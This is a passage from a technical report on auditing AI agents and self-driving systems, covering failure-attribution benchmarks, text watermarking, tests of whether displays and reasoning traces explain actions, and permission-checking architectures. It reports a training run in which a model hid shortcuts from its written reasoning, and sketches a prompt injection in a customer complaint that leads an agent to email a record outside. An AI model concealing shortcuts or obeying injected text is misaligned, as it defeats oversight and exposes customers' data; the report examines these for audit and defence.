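| Guo and colleagues, Jev | 66.7% / 54.0% | 58.6% / 31.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% / 52.4% | 67.9% / 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 4.8 | 61.9% / 46.0% | 78.6% / 39.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5 | 66.7% / 50.8% | 82.1% / 35.7% |

The first row shows the results when the correct answer is not supplied. The best step accuracy is now about 54% on short logs and 39% on long ones. The gaps between the leading entries mean little because the test sets appear to be small. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with only 63 short and 28 long logs, so a single long log would change a score by 3.6 points.

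Zheng and colleagues also studied the internal activity of seven small open models. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, to identify the failing step. The largest Qwen model they tested identified the step in 14.3% of short logs with the best prompt, while the probe identified it in 47.6%. They then strengthened the link between the parts of the network that seemed to locate the error and the parts that produce the answer. This change, which they call *grafting*, raised the same model's score to 30.2%. They conclude that the models' internal activity contains more information about the error than their answers do.

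The probe had an advantage over the prompts, though, because it was trained on logs that the experts had already labeled. It could have learned where in a log such labels tend to fall. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that, on one set of tasks, rules that used only a step's position, not its content, reached up to 96.4% agreement with conventional labels. Such rules did no better than chance on failures with a verified decisive step.

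### What fuller records add

Who&When logs show what each agent wrote, but not the exact instructions it received, the part of the conversation it could see, or any material the system inserted. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs.

They therefore collected 220 new failures with complete records of the inputs. They also kept what they call metadata, such as the list of agents, their instructions and tools, and the documents and code that define the system's architecture. They removed parts of the record to see how much accuracy fell. The program tested here could look things up in the log and had the correct answer to each task.

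| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The second row comes closest to direct evidence that knowing a system's architecture helps an investigator. Without the metadata, accuracy fell by 9 points for identifying the agent and 7 points for identifying the step. But the metadata described each system's own design, and the experiment did not test the architecture documents separately from the agents' instructions. The result shows that documentation is useful, as the Uber case did, but it does not show whether a common architecture would add anything.

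TraceElephant's results give little support to the idea that one way of dividing an agent makes failures much easier to diagnose. With the full record, step accuracy was 30.6% for CaptainAgent, 30.8% for Magentic-One and 29.6% for SWE-Agent, a single-agent programming system in which functions such as planning and tool use count as the parts. The systems did different tasks, so the near-identical scores could be a coincidence.

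The timing of the error made a bigger difference, at least in Magentic-One. The software found the decisive step 8% of the time when it fell in the first third of the run and 52% of the time when it fell in the last third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later, when many other messages also look suspicious.

Chen and colleagues also kept each system runnable, so that software could return to a suspected step, change it and run the system again. This raised step accuracy only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%, and auditors of deployed agents will often be unable to rerun them this way.

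### When the names are gone

An auditor may have only the final text, without a log of which agent wrote which sentence. This can happen when an employee copies an agent's answer into a report and someone forwards the report, while the log stays on the company's server or is lost. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) proposes *implicit execution tracing*, a method that marks the text itself.

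Each agent has a secret key. As the agent writes, software uses the key and the preceding words to make some words slightly more likely to come next and others slightly less likely. Readers don't notice the difference, and accuracy did not fall significantly in tests on arithmetic and school mathematics. An auditor who holds all the keys can later score each stretch of text against each key. The best-fitting key identifies the agent that wrote the stretch, and a change in the best-fitting key shows where another agent took over.

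With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the agent that wrote it. Language models guessing from the unmarked text attributed at most 32% correctly. The researchers then removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and tried to attribute the failures with the all-at-once method.

| Logs | Right agent, names present | Right agent, names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Without marks | 54.3% | 4.2% |
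| With marks | 54.2% | 24.5% |

The marks recovered much of the loss, but 24.5% is still poor. The 54.3% in the table matches the 2025 result for the short logs, where picking an agent at random from the list was right 29.1% of the time. Once the names were removed, step accuracy was about 10% with or without the marks.

Implicit execution tracing also requires every agent to cooperate when it generates text. Heavy rewriting wears the marks away, and the researchers did not test the method against anyone trying to forge or remove them. The marks identify the agent that wrote a sentence, but a different agent or source may have caused the error in it. If the reader agent in the clinic example faithfully copies a wrong figure, the mark on "48,000" still identifies the reader agent. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues therefore treat this kind of recovery as a fallback for when logs are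 missing, not as a substitute for them.

### Named parts, shared causes

Even a complete log with reliable names might not show a separate cause for each failure. Engineers ran into this problem well before language-model agents existed. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google called it *entanglement*. A trained model adjusts to all its inputs together, so a change in one input can alter how the model should use all the others. They summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also warned against chains of models in which each model learns to correct the one before it, because improving a single model can then make the whole system less accurate.

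Suppose one model reads population figures and always reports them 10% too low. A second model, trained on the first one's output, learns to correct this by dividing by 0.9. For a town of 60,000, the first model reports 54,000 and the second turns this into 60,000. An engineer then fixes the first model, so it reports 60,000 and the second turns this into 66,667. In the log, the first step is now correct and the second is wrong, even though only the first model was changed.

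In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied such effects in a working system that wrote captions for photographs. One part listed words for what was in the picture, a second composed candidate captions from those words, and a third chose the best caption. The researchers had crowd workers correct one part's output, passed the correction on to the remaining parts, and asked people to judge the result. Errors could grow or disappear as they passed through the system, and improving one part's output could make the caption worse. Although each part had a clear job and a readable output, it was hard to tell which one had caused a bad caption.

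Language-model agents can be entangled in the same way. Suppose the planner in the clinic example picks the census at step 3, as it should, but the census is a 400-page document that the reader can't handle. The reader returns a figure for the whole region, and the answer is even further off than before. The first-error rule avoids this complication by assuming that everything after the corrected step goes right, which might not happen in an actual second run.

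*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that does run the rest again. It tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as a cause if at least one of them leads to success. Chance can interfere with this, because language models don't give the same output every time. Suppose a system would succeed in one out of five reruns even with no correction at all. With five tries, the probability of at least one success is

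$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

so a perfectly harmless step would look like a cause two times out of three. *ReplayRCA* (2026) instead measures the difference between two success rates when the run continues, which guards against this kind of luck. Its score shows whether a diagnosis leads to an effective repair, and an effective repair need not address the earliest cause. Many other methods never rerun anything. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that researchers define causes by what would have happened otherwise, but mostly assign them by reading transcripts.

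All the agents in the CaptainAgent teams ran on the same model, and agents that share a model can also share its errors. The checker may approve the old web page because of the same weakness that led the planner to rely on it. Rewriting the planner's instructions would not fix that weakness.

Tests with planted errors suggest that attribution is much easier when there is one known cause. For a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, researchers replayed runs up to a chosen point and inserted a single error, producing 12,326 labels that did not depend on human judgement. Guo and colleagues found the right step 80.9% of the time on Magentic-One runs from this benchmark, compared with 31.0% on Magentic-One's natural failures. Some of that gap comes from length, since accuracy on planted errors fell to 56.1% in runs of more than seven steps, and the natural logs are much longer.

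The study's check of how agents used information gave a similar result. When the check flagged an agent for misusing what it received, that agent's message was the decisive step 59.5% of the time in the planted cases and 11.9% of the time in Who&When's natural failures. Either natural runs contain many misuses that don't affect the outcome, or the check raises many false alarms on them. The study doesn't establish which.

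### Records, methods or causes?

Weak methods explain a large part of the poor results in 2025. The Who&When logs and labels haven't changed since then, but methods now pick the wrong step about 45% less often on short logs and a third less often on long ones. Stronger models will probably reduce these errors further.

Missing records account for less of the difficulty, at least in the one experiment that measured their effect. In TraceElephant, adding inputs and metadata to the outputs cut errors in identifying the failed step by about a sixth, and being able to rerun the system cut them a little further. This probably understates the value of records in a real audit, because even the outputs-only logs in that experiment were complete and named the agents correctly. When Nian and colleagues removed the names, accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 54.3% to 4.2%.

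No study has measured how many of the remaining errors come from shared causes. Better models should correctly identify the cause of more failures that have only one, but they can't find a single decisive step in failures that don't have one, which include most of the retail failures. On those, a higher score might only mean that a model has learned the annotators' conventions.

An auditor can still use the clinic log to prove that the planner chose the old page and that the checker approved the result, whichever of them a benchmark would count as responsible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a verdict come with enough evidence for another reviewer to challenge it. For the clinic failure, that evidence would have to include the rule for choosing between step 3 and step 7, which a standard could set in advance.

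## Do end-to-end learned systems defeat the approach?

An auditor of the clinic system could at least read every message between its parts. Many newer driving systems either pass no readable messages between input and action or display a picture of the road that may have little to do with how they steer. A standard that required separate modules would have to forbid such systems or describe them as having parts they lack.

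### What "end-to-end" means

Engineers train a driving network by comparing the path it plans with a better one, such as the path a good human driver took. They work backwards through the network, adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the difference. In a traditional modular pipeline, this correction stops at the edge of each module, so a bad plan never changes the perception network, which the perception team trains on labelled pictures. In end-to-end training, the correction runs from the planned path back to the sensor input.

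Developers can train either a single network or several linked networks end-to-end. Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that engineers call the single network "monolithic" end-to-end and the linked networks "modular" end-to-end. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, and that "you can still have modules and train things end-to-end".

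| Design | What passes between the parts | What fixes its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | Object lists, forecasts, paths | Engineers, in advance |
| Jointly trained networks | Learned numbers, often with readable objects alongside | Training, except for the readable objects |
| Single network | Nothing with a name | Training |

Joint training can also change what a named interface means. At a conference in Vienna, Mathias Pillin, the technology chief of Bosch Mobility, presented a design with blocks for perception, fusion and planning, and praised how the interfaces between them adapt during training. That helps Bosch's engineers, but an auditor might find that a message called "objects" means something slightly different after each software update. The planner may also have learned to correct a recurring error in the message, like the second model in the earlier population example.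 Yoshida reports that when someone in the audience asked how interpretable the interfaces were, Pillin had no good answer or didn't understand the question.

### The case for learning the whole task

The strongest objection to hand-designed interfaces is that they lose information. A perception module might report "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, walking at 1.3 metres per second" and omit that she is looking at her phone and has one foot off the kerb. A planner that receives only this report cannot recover those details. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. A learned description of the pedestrian can include the position of her head and legs if that helps.

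Errors also accumulate along a pipeline. If each of four stages handled 99% of situations correctly, and any mistake spoiled the result, the whole system would get only $0.99^4 \approx 96\%$ right. With joint training, the planner can learn which perception mistakes are common and allow for them.

Some decisions are also hard to write down as rules. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, gives the example of a large puddle that a car can avoid only by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which he says that a network trained on human driving learns such value judgements from the data. The blogger qwagrox quotes more of the post, in which Elluswamy also calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined" and argues that end-to-end systems gain more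 from additional data and computing power.

Wayve, a London company that sells driving software to carmakers, offers its expansion as evidence for end-to-end learning. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that Wayve gave journalists rides in a Nissan in Tokyo four months after first driving there. Waymo opposes pure end-to-end driving but accepts much of the case for it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) dismisses the industry's early collections of specialised parts as "modular spaghetti" and recommends fewer, larger models.

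A fair measurement of the gain is much harder to find. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* states that by 2024–2025 end-to-end networks had begun to surpass modular systems in performance and passenger comfort. Waymo's best-known figure, a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries, compares its cars with human drivers, not with another design. A fair test would put both designs in the same car, with the same sensors and a similar amount of training data, but none of the companies' accounts discussed here includes one. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu of Reuters in July 2026 that end-to-end models should be faster to develop, but declined to call either technology safer.

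Academic researchers do publish comparisons, but their usual measure is weak. They take recorded drives from a public collection such as nuScenes and calculate how far each planned path is from the one the human driver took. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this error barely changed when the planner lost its perception input. The car's current motion largely predicts its path over the next few seconds, so a planner can score well while making little use of its perception input. An advantage of a few centimetres on this measure would be a poor reason to choose a system either with or without readable parts.

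### What the companies build, and what they stand to gain

Tesla and Wayve argue for a single network. Elluswamy concedes that Tesla once preferred a modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug". Tesla has since built other tools for examining its network, including one that reconstructs the scene around the car in 3D within milliseconds. As Understanding AI notes, hopes for self-driving have pushed up Tesla's share price, and investors have rewarded Wayve for the same pitch. Both companies therefore have a reason to play down whatever modularity their systems have. Wayve's diagram, for example, includes a "safety expert sub-system".

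Kendall accepts that it was reasonable to call end-to-end learning uninterpretable five or ten years ago, but says that good tools for interpreting it now exist. He also thinks it is "naive" to expect to trace a complex machine's behavior to one line of code or any other single cause. He thinks hybrids of learned driving and hard rules can combine the worst of both. Kendall is probably right about single causes, since many of the failed agent runs in the previous section had none. But an auditor can still learn a lot by asking a more modest question, such as whether the car would have braked if the cyclist had not been there.

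Wayve has raised $2.8 billion and wants to license its software for any make of car, so a standard that required it to add particular modules or maps would be expensive. Eiichi Akashi, technology chief at Nissan, a Wayve customer, told Shirouzu that Wayve's system is the most advanced, but that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

Waymo trains several large networks jointly. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a fast network that combines camera, laser and radar data, and a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. These parts exchange *embeddings*, long lists of numbers whose meaning the networks learned. The system also produces explicit objects and road elements, which Waymo uses for safety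 checks, simulation and training. A separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based", so the earlier caution about learned checkers applies to it.

Waymo says this mixture is necessary for safety, and it may be. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt also favour a company with 15 years of testing.

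General Motors has chosen a similar compromise, which *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) compares with the alternatives. A shared network turns sensor data into embeddings, and a *perception decoder* turns those into readable tracks and maps. The path planner receives both the embeddings and the decoded output, and *guardrails* based on physics and drivable space act on the path it produces. Agarwal, who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, claims that this design makes failures easier to attribute, but gives no measurements. GM plans to derive all its products, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, from this one system, so it would benefit from a safety argument that regulators accept across the whole range.

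An auditor can't use the readable objects at Waymo and GM in quite the same way as the object list in a traditional pipeline, although they look similar. In a traditional pipeline, the planner receives information about a cyclist only if the cyclist is on the list. GM's planner also receives the embeddings, which may encode the cyclist even when the cyclist is not on the list. If the cyclist is missing from the log, the auditor can't conclude that the planner had no information about the cyclist.

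### When does a display explain an action?

Let $x$ be the sensor data, $z$ the internal state that the network computes from it, $d$ the object list decoded from $z$ for the auditor, and $a$ the action. In the simplest case,

$$z = f(x), \qquad d = g(z), \qquad a = h(z)$$

Here the list is a side branch that nothing else in the car uses. It explains the action only if changing the list's contents as encoded in $z$ also changes $a$. In a modular pipeline, where $a = h(d)$, the auditor can change the list itself. GM's design is closer to $a = h(d, z)$, so the auditor would have to try both changes.

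Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing behind another vehicle. Let $p$ be 1 if the network's internal state registers a pedestrian on the crossing, and $b$ be 1 if it registers brake lights on the vehicle in front. The display shows a pedestrian whenever $p = 1$. The network has learned to brake, in metres per second squared, by

$$a = 0.1\,p + 5\,b$$

because in its training data the vehicle in front had nearly always braked for the pedestrian first.

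| Scene | $p$ | $b$ | Display | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1 | 1 | Pedestrian | 5.1 |
| Pedestrian removed | 0 | 1 | No pedestrian | 5.0 |
| Brake lights removed | 1 | 0 | Pedestrian | 0.1 |

The display is correct in every row. An auditor who saw only the recorded drive would see that the car detected a pedestrian and braked firmly, and would probably be satisfied. Removing the pedestrian shows that the braking depended on something else. The last row also describes the next day, when there is no vehicle in front and the car displays the pedestrian but hardly slows down.

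The test can miss objects that the network uses. If the network had instead learned $a = 5\max(p, b)$, either sign of danger would be enough on its own, so removing only the pedestrian or only the brake lights would change nothing. The auditor would have to remove both to see an effect. A scene with 50 objects has 1,225 pairs, so in practice an auditor would test only the suspicious ones. A large change after removing an object is therefore good evidence that the network used it, but no change is weaker evidence that it didn't.

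### Running the test on driving networks

Guo and colleagues, who work for the carmaker Geely, ran a version of this test on SparseDrive, a public end-to-end planner. In 81 moments from nuScenes drives, they deleted detected road users from the planner's internal state one at a time and measured how much the planned path changed. They also used simple physics to score whether each road user was relevant, based on its distance from the car's path, its time to collision and its type. Deleting a relevant road user changed the path by 4.6% on average, while deleting an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%.

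So SparseDrive mostly responds to the right things, and an object list would be a fair guide to its behaviour on average, but the list can mislead in single frames. The most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the path by 4.8% on average, about as much as a typical relevant one. This comparison exaggerates the problem a little, because it sets the worst of up to 50 candidates against an average. But the exceptions still matter to crash investigators, who study single moments.

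The researchers tested the physics score in simulation, on a planner they had built with known bad habits such as braking for mailboxes. A method that flagged every influential object was right only 34% of the time, because it also flagged the vehicles and pedestrians the planner ought to brake for. Adding the physics score raised this to 95%. An auditor who runs the deletion test therefore also needs an independent standard for which objects should have influenced the planner.

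*What Do They See?* (2026) erased objects from the camera images of 210 nuScenes scenes, rather than from the internal state, and gave the edited images to the driving model Alpamayo 1. Vehicles and pedestrians in the car's path influenced the model most, and traffic lights influenced it far more than their size in the image would suggest. In some scenes, though, the model responded strongly to objects that a human driver would consider irrelevant.

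A planner can also use the car's own motion as a shortcut. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) argues that conventional designs mix the car's speed and direction into the scene data, so the planner can rely on them and ignore the road. It proposes an architecture in which one branch of the network encodes the scene without that information and plans from the surroundings alone. This reduced reliance on the shortcut and still gave leading scores on nuScenes, although on the same kind of measure that Guo and colleagues criticise. A standard could plausibly require this sort of separation, because the separation controls what information reaches a decision without fixing how the network represents it.

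### A display that the planner must use

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional went further and forced a planner to act on readable concepts. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they inserted a module called CW-Net into the middle of an existing planner. The module turns the planner's internal state into concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", and the last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose a path. The researchers trained it on 130 million labelled scenes. Tomov's *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) reports that its driving performance was within 1% of that of leading planners.

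In tests on a private track, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, but a separate emergency system was doing the braking. The safety driver had assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The concepts showed that the car had detected the cyclist, but that the planner was not using this detection and had chosen a path that would have ended in a collision. An inspector with only a video, an object list and a record of the brakes would have found a cyclist, a correct detection and a stop, and might have passed the planner as safe.

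In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" as the active concept. No vehicle was there, but the concept correctly identified what had made the car stop. Tomov says this helped the researchers resolve the problem.

CW-Net passes the test of causal use because its designers connected it so that its concepts affect the car's actions. The concepts can still fail to match the road, as the cone case shows. The set of concepts also reflects what people thought to include, like the list of conditions for passing in the NIST example. The experiments found that safety drivers and volunteers could predict the car's behaviour better, but did not test whether investigators found faults faster. Motional also used an earlier, experimental planner with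 known gaps. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that a readable middle layer must greatly reduce performance.

### Can a car explain itself in words?

Some driving models write a sentence about what they are doing, such as "nudge right due to the stopped truck", before they plan a path. Such a sentence is a *reasoning trace*, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action. If the path depended on the sentence, a log of these sentences would be more convenient than any object list.

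Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They changed the meaning of a model's own text, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model plan again from the same images. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to account for sensitivity to wording. For comparison, they measured how much the path changed when they blanked the cameras. They also checked how often the original path ended on the side stated in the text. The table shows the three models tested on one set of 349 driving events.

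| Model | Largest effect of changed meaning, as a share of blanking the cameras | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 71 of 155 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| AutoVLA | 10% | 66 of 74 |

AutoVLA's text usually describes its driving accurately but explains it poorly. The car went the way the text stated about nine times in ten, yet replacing the text with a string of dots moved the path further than reversing the stated decision did. The most likely reason is that the text and the path both follow from the images, so they agree without one causing the other. An auditor who checked only whether the text matched the driving would not notice that the text is a poor explanation.

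Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as weak, but they compare it with the effect of blanking every camera, which is a drastic change. For Alpamayo-1.5, the 19% is a shift of about 2.1 metres at the end of the path, more than half the width of a typical lane. The model's low direction score may also overstate the mismatch, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right will still end up to the right. A fairer summary is that the text influences this model's path but does not determine it.

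Alpamayo-1.5 and Alpamayo-R1 share an architecture and differ only in the last stage of training. All three ways of changing the meaning of the written reasoning substantially affected Alpamayo-1.5, while only one substantially affected Alpamayo-R1. A standard could describe both models identically, but an auditor would still have to trust their written reasoning to different degrees.

The researchers also erased from the images the object that a model had given as its reason. The new text never mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the text.

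### Agents made of calls to one model

A language-model agent may have a planner, a memory and a critic that are all calls to the same model with different instructions. These parts are likely to share weaknesses, but the boundaries between them are still real. In an ordinary design, each call starts afresh from the text it receives. If the call that writes an email receives only the planner's instructions, then everything the planner contributed is in those instructions, where the auditor can read it.

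Developers often give the writing call much more than that, such as the whole conversation and the customer's file. That call can then produce the email without using the plan, just as GM's planner could in principle work without using the object list. If the model writes the plan, the criticism and the email in a single reply, the headings don't separate the steps, because the model has access to the full task throughout.

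An auditor can test this more easily in the office agent than in a car, because text is easier to edit than a network's internal state. Suppose the agent disclosed a customer's address, and its plan included "give the full contact details". To guard against chance, the auditor reruns the writing call 20 times with the original plan and 20 times with that line removed. If the address appears in 19 runs with the line and 1 without it, the plan caused the disclosure. If it appears in 19 with the line and 18 without it, the writer would have included the address from the file anyway, so correcting the planner won't help. The test requires the exact text that the call received, which many logs omit.

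The same approach works for the other parts. The auditor can test the critic by changing its "approve" to "reject" and checking whether the email still goes out. The auditor can test the memory by deleting a stored note and checking whether the next action changes. Sometimes a part that looks important in the design document will turn out to have no effect on what the agent does.

### Beliefs and plans in plain language

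*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that language agents should be easier to inspect than other learned systems. A language agent stores its observations, goals and plans as ordinary sentences and looks them up when it decides what to do. A person can read these sentences to find out what the agent is trying to achieve. With a system trained purely by trial and error, the person would have to decode the same information from millions of numbers. The argument depends on the architecture because the architecture makes the stored sentences feed into later decisions.

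This is a claim about causal use, and it holds to the extent that the sentences pass the test. It is most convincing for a stored plan that a later call must read to act. It is much weaker for the reasoning that a model writes within one reply, since the model could reach the same answer without it. The argument also does not explain the language model itself. An auditor may read "goal: resolve the complaint quickly" in the memory and still not know why that goal led the model to send the whole customer file.

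Training can make a reasoning trace misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone monitoring only the text. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

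An auditor would need to know how the developer had trained the agent before judging how far to trust such traces. An agent's admission in a trace that it skipped a check is useful evidence, but the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that it did the check.

The same caution applies to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's stored plans if developers train agents on them. A company that penalised its agent for writing suspicious plans could end up with innocent-looking plans and the same behaviour. But the behaviour would be harder to hide if later calls really depend on the plan, because the next call is less likely to carry out a step that the plan leaves out.

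### What interpretability tools can add

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent and how the network uses them. If they succeeded completely, nobody would need to prescribe modules, because an auditor could find the equivalent of a perception or planning stage inside any network.

Researchers have no complete account of how any large network reaches its outputs, and they are not close to one. But they can translate some of a network's internal activity into readable terms. CW-Net does this for a fixed set of driving concepts, and similar tools for language models produce words or short descriptions.

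For an auditor, such a translation is another version of the list $d$. Suppose a tool reads an agent's internal activity and produces "the user has not approved this email". That information may be present in the network without affecting what the agent does, just as the pedestrian registered in the toy example without making the car brake. Researchers can check by altering the activity that the tool suggests is relevant and watching whether the agent still sends the email. This is useful for investigating one incident, but it answers only one question about one version of the model and doesn't provide a fixed set of parts that every auditor could expect to find.

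Access is a further limit. Guo and colleagues could run their test because SparseDrive is public and they could delete objects from its internal state. An outside auditor of a commercial car or agent would need the developer to provide the exact version of the model, the stored inputs and a way to rerun the model on them. In Tempe, the NTSB depended on Uber to supply the record, but the record was finished and the NTSB could read it. An auditor of an end-to-end learned system may depend on the company for the experiments as well.

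### Where the approach fails and where it survives

The approach fails inside a network because training creates no perception or planning stage with agreed duties. A regulator who required such a stage would be banning the design, and nobody has measured well how much performance would be lost. Requiring a display of detected objects would avoid the ban but could mislead, as the cyclist on Motional's track shows. Mauricio Muñoz, an engineer at the research centre AI Sweden, told Yoshida that finding where something went wrong becomes "just short of impossible" in an end-to-end system. The deletion tests suggest that this is too pessimistic about finding out what a network responded to, but they don't identify a faulty part.

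The approach still works at interfaces that the system actually uses. Agents and jointly trained cars have such interfaces, as do traditional pipelines, and designers can create more by limiting what each part receives. A standard could require developers to state, for every readable record, which part reads it, what other information reaches that part, and how much the action changes when someone edits the record. Developers would have to repeat the measurement after each round of training, since the two Alpamayo models show how much training alone can change the result. The rule would apply equally to GM's object tracks and an office agent's plan, without requiring either developer to adopt the other's parts.

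The approach also works at the system's inputs and outputs. Every self-driving car receives sensor data and sends commands to its brakes, and every agent acts through tools, whatever their internal design. Waymo's separate layer can check a proposed path without an explanation of how the network chose it, and a mail gateway can likewise record an agent's email.

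## Could a standard fix the boundary around the model instead of its inside?

On its own, a language model can only produce text. Conventional software chooses which documents the model receives, holds the credentials it acts under, and turns its requests into database queries and emails. A standard could therefore leave the model opaque and specify the *mediation points* around it, the places where software outside the model checks and records an action before it takes effect. The company mail gateway that revealed an unlogged fourth email earlier in this report could be one. Several such designs appeared in 2026, some with test results.

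### One decision, enforced in four places

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) starts from a weakness in ordinary company security. When an agent acts, a firewall, an identity provider, a check on the computer and a data classification system may each decide separately whether to allow it. None of them has the agent's whole plan, and each writes its own log. An agent can read a confidential report and then email an outsider without any check catching the combination, because each action is allowed on its own.

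Tallam's design makes the decision once, in a *reasoning plane*. Despite its name, this has nothing to do with how the model reasons. It is separate software that applies written rules to the proposed action, the agent's plan, its history in the session and the delegation chain. It then sends instructions to four enforcement planes, which control systems that most companies already have. For an email from the office agent, the instructions might be:

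| Plane | What it controls | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Which services the agent can reach | Connect only to the mail gateway |
| Identity | Which credentials the agent holds | Issue a credential for sending email that expires in five minutes |
| Endpoint | Where the action runs | Run only on an approved server |
| Data | Which data the agent can retrieve | Retrieve only this customer's record |

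By default, the action does not go ahead if a plane that must act first fails to carry out its instruction. Each plane reports what it did, and the system combines the reports into one signed audit record, so an auditor no longer has to match four logs by timestamp. The record also contains the full delegation chain, the decision, the rules behind it and links to related records.

Tallam adds that an auditor can reproduce any decision, because the same inputs always give the same result. Those inputs include the action and the session history, but the formal definition of the record doesn't list either as a separate part. A builder who followed the definition literally might leave out the email's text, which is what the recipient complained about.

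The design has seven mediation points. Software checks the agent's work when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, selects a tool, writes the tool's arguments, commits the action and receives the result, and when the system seals the record. Besides allowing or blocking an action, the software can pause the agent, ask a person, reduce the agent's permissions, rewrite the action, wait for a condition to hold, or undo what the agent has done, although some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Rewriting complicates audits because the software returns the new version to the agent as if the agent had proposed it, so the agent's own transcript may contain arguments that the model never wrote. Auditors can see both versions only in a record made outside the agent.

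Some of these points are much more reliable than others. Every tool call has to pass from the agent to the tool, so software can always check it there. Tallam considers the plan the most powerful place to intervene, because the software can reject a bad sequence before any step runs. But some agents never write a plan down, and others may write one and then act on something else, as the driving models did with their stated reasons. Approving a plan is a useful safeguard only if the later steps depend on it or the software checks those steps too.

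### Whose permissions count?

Suppose an employee asks a planner agent to tell colleagues about a customer's complaint. The planner reads the customer's record, writes a summary and asks an executor agent to send it. The executor uses a general-purpose mail account with broad permissions.

| Permission | Employee | Planner | Executor | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | Yes | Yes | No | No |
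| Send internal email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send external email | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Approve refunds | Yes | No | No | No |
| Delete mailboxes | No | No | Yes | No |

Tallam's rule is that an agent may use a permission only if everyone in its delegation chain has it. If $K_0$, $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the permissions of the employee, the planner and the executor, the permissions in effect are their intersection:

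$$K^* = K_0 \cap K_1 \cap K_2 = \{\text{send internal email}\}$$

Suppose that text hidden in the customer's complaint tricks the executor into trying to email the record to an outside address. A system that checked only the executor's account or only the employee's permissions would allow this. The intersection rule blocks the email because the planner lacks permission to send it. The planner can still read the customer's record, because at that point the chain contains only the employee and the planner.

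The design also forbids anyone to pass on a permission they don't hold. If everyone in the chain follows this rule, the executor already receives only "send internal email", and the intersection serves as a second check. Permissions also expire, and an agent can't pass one on for longer than it holds it. Expiry matters because the chain stores what each party held at the time of delegation. If the employee leaves the company at noon, a delegation made that morning could remain valid until it expires, so Tallam recommends short expiry periods with regular renewal.

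The intersection limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but not their content or order. For example, the executor's permissions allow an internal email that sends the customer's medical history to the whole company. To prevent dangerous sequences, Tallam adds rules about the session, such as removing permission to send external email once the agent has read a confidential file. Approvals also depend on what an action does, rather than its name. Otherwise, an agent that needed approval to email a file to an outsider could avoid it by attaching the file to a meeting invitation.

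In Tallam's tests, the program computed the right intersection for all 5,000 randomly generated chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator lacked. A decision took about 5 to 15 millionths of a second on average. These results show that the rule is easy to program and quick to apply. But the agent and the four enforcement planes were simulated, so the tests don't measure how well the rule would work in a company where nobody has written down exactly what each employee and agent may do. Tallam warns that companies systematically underestimate the work of writing this down.

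### Testing a checkpoint in front of the tools
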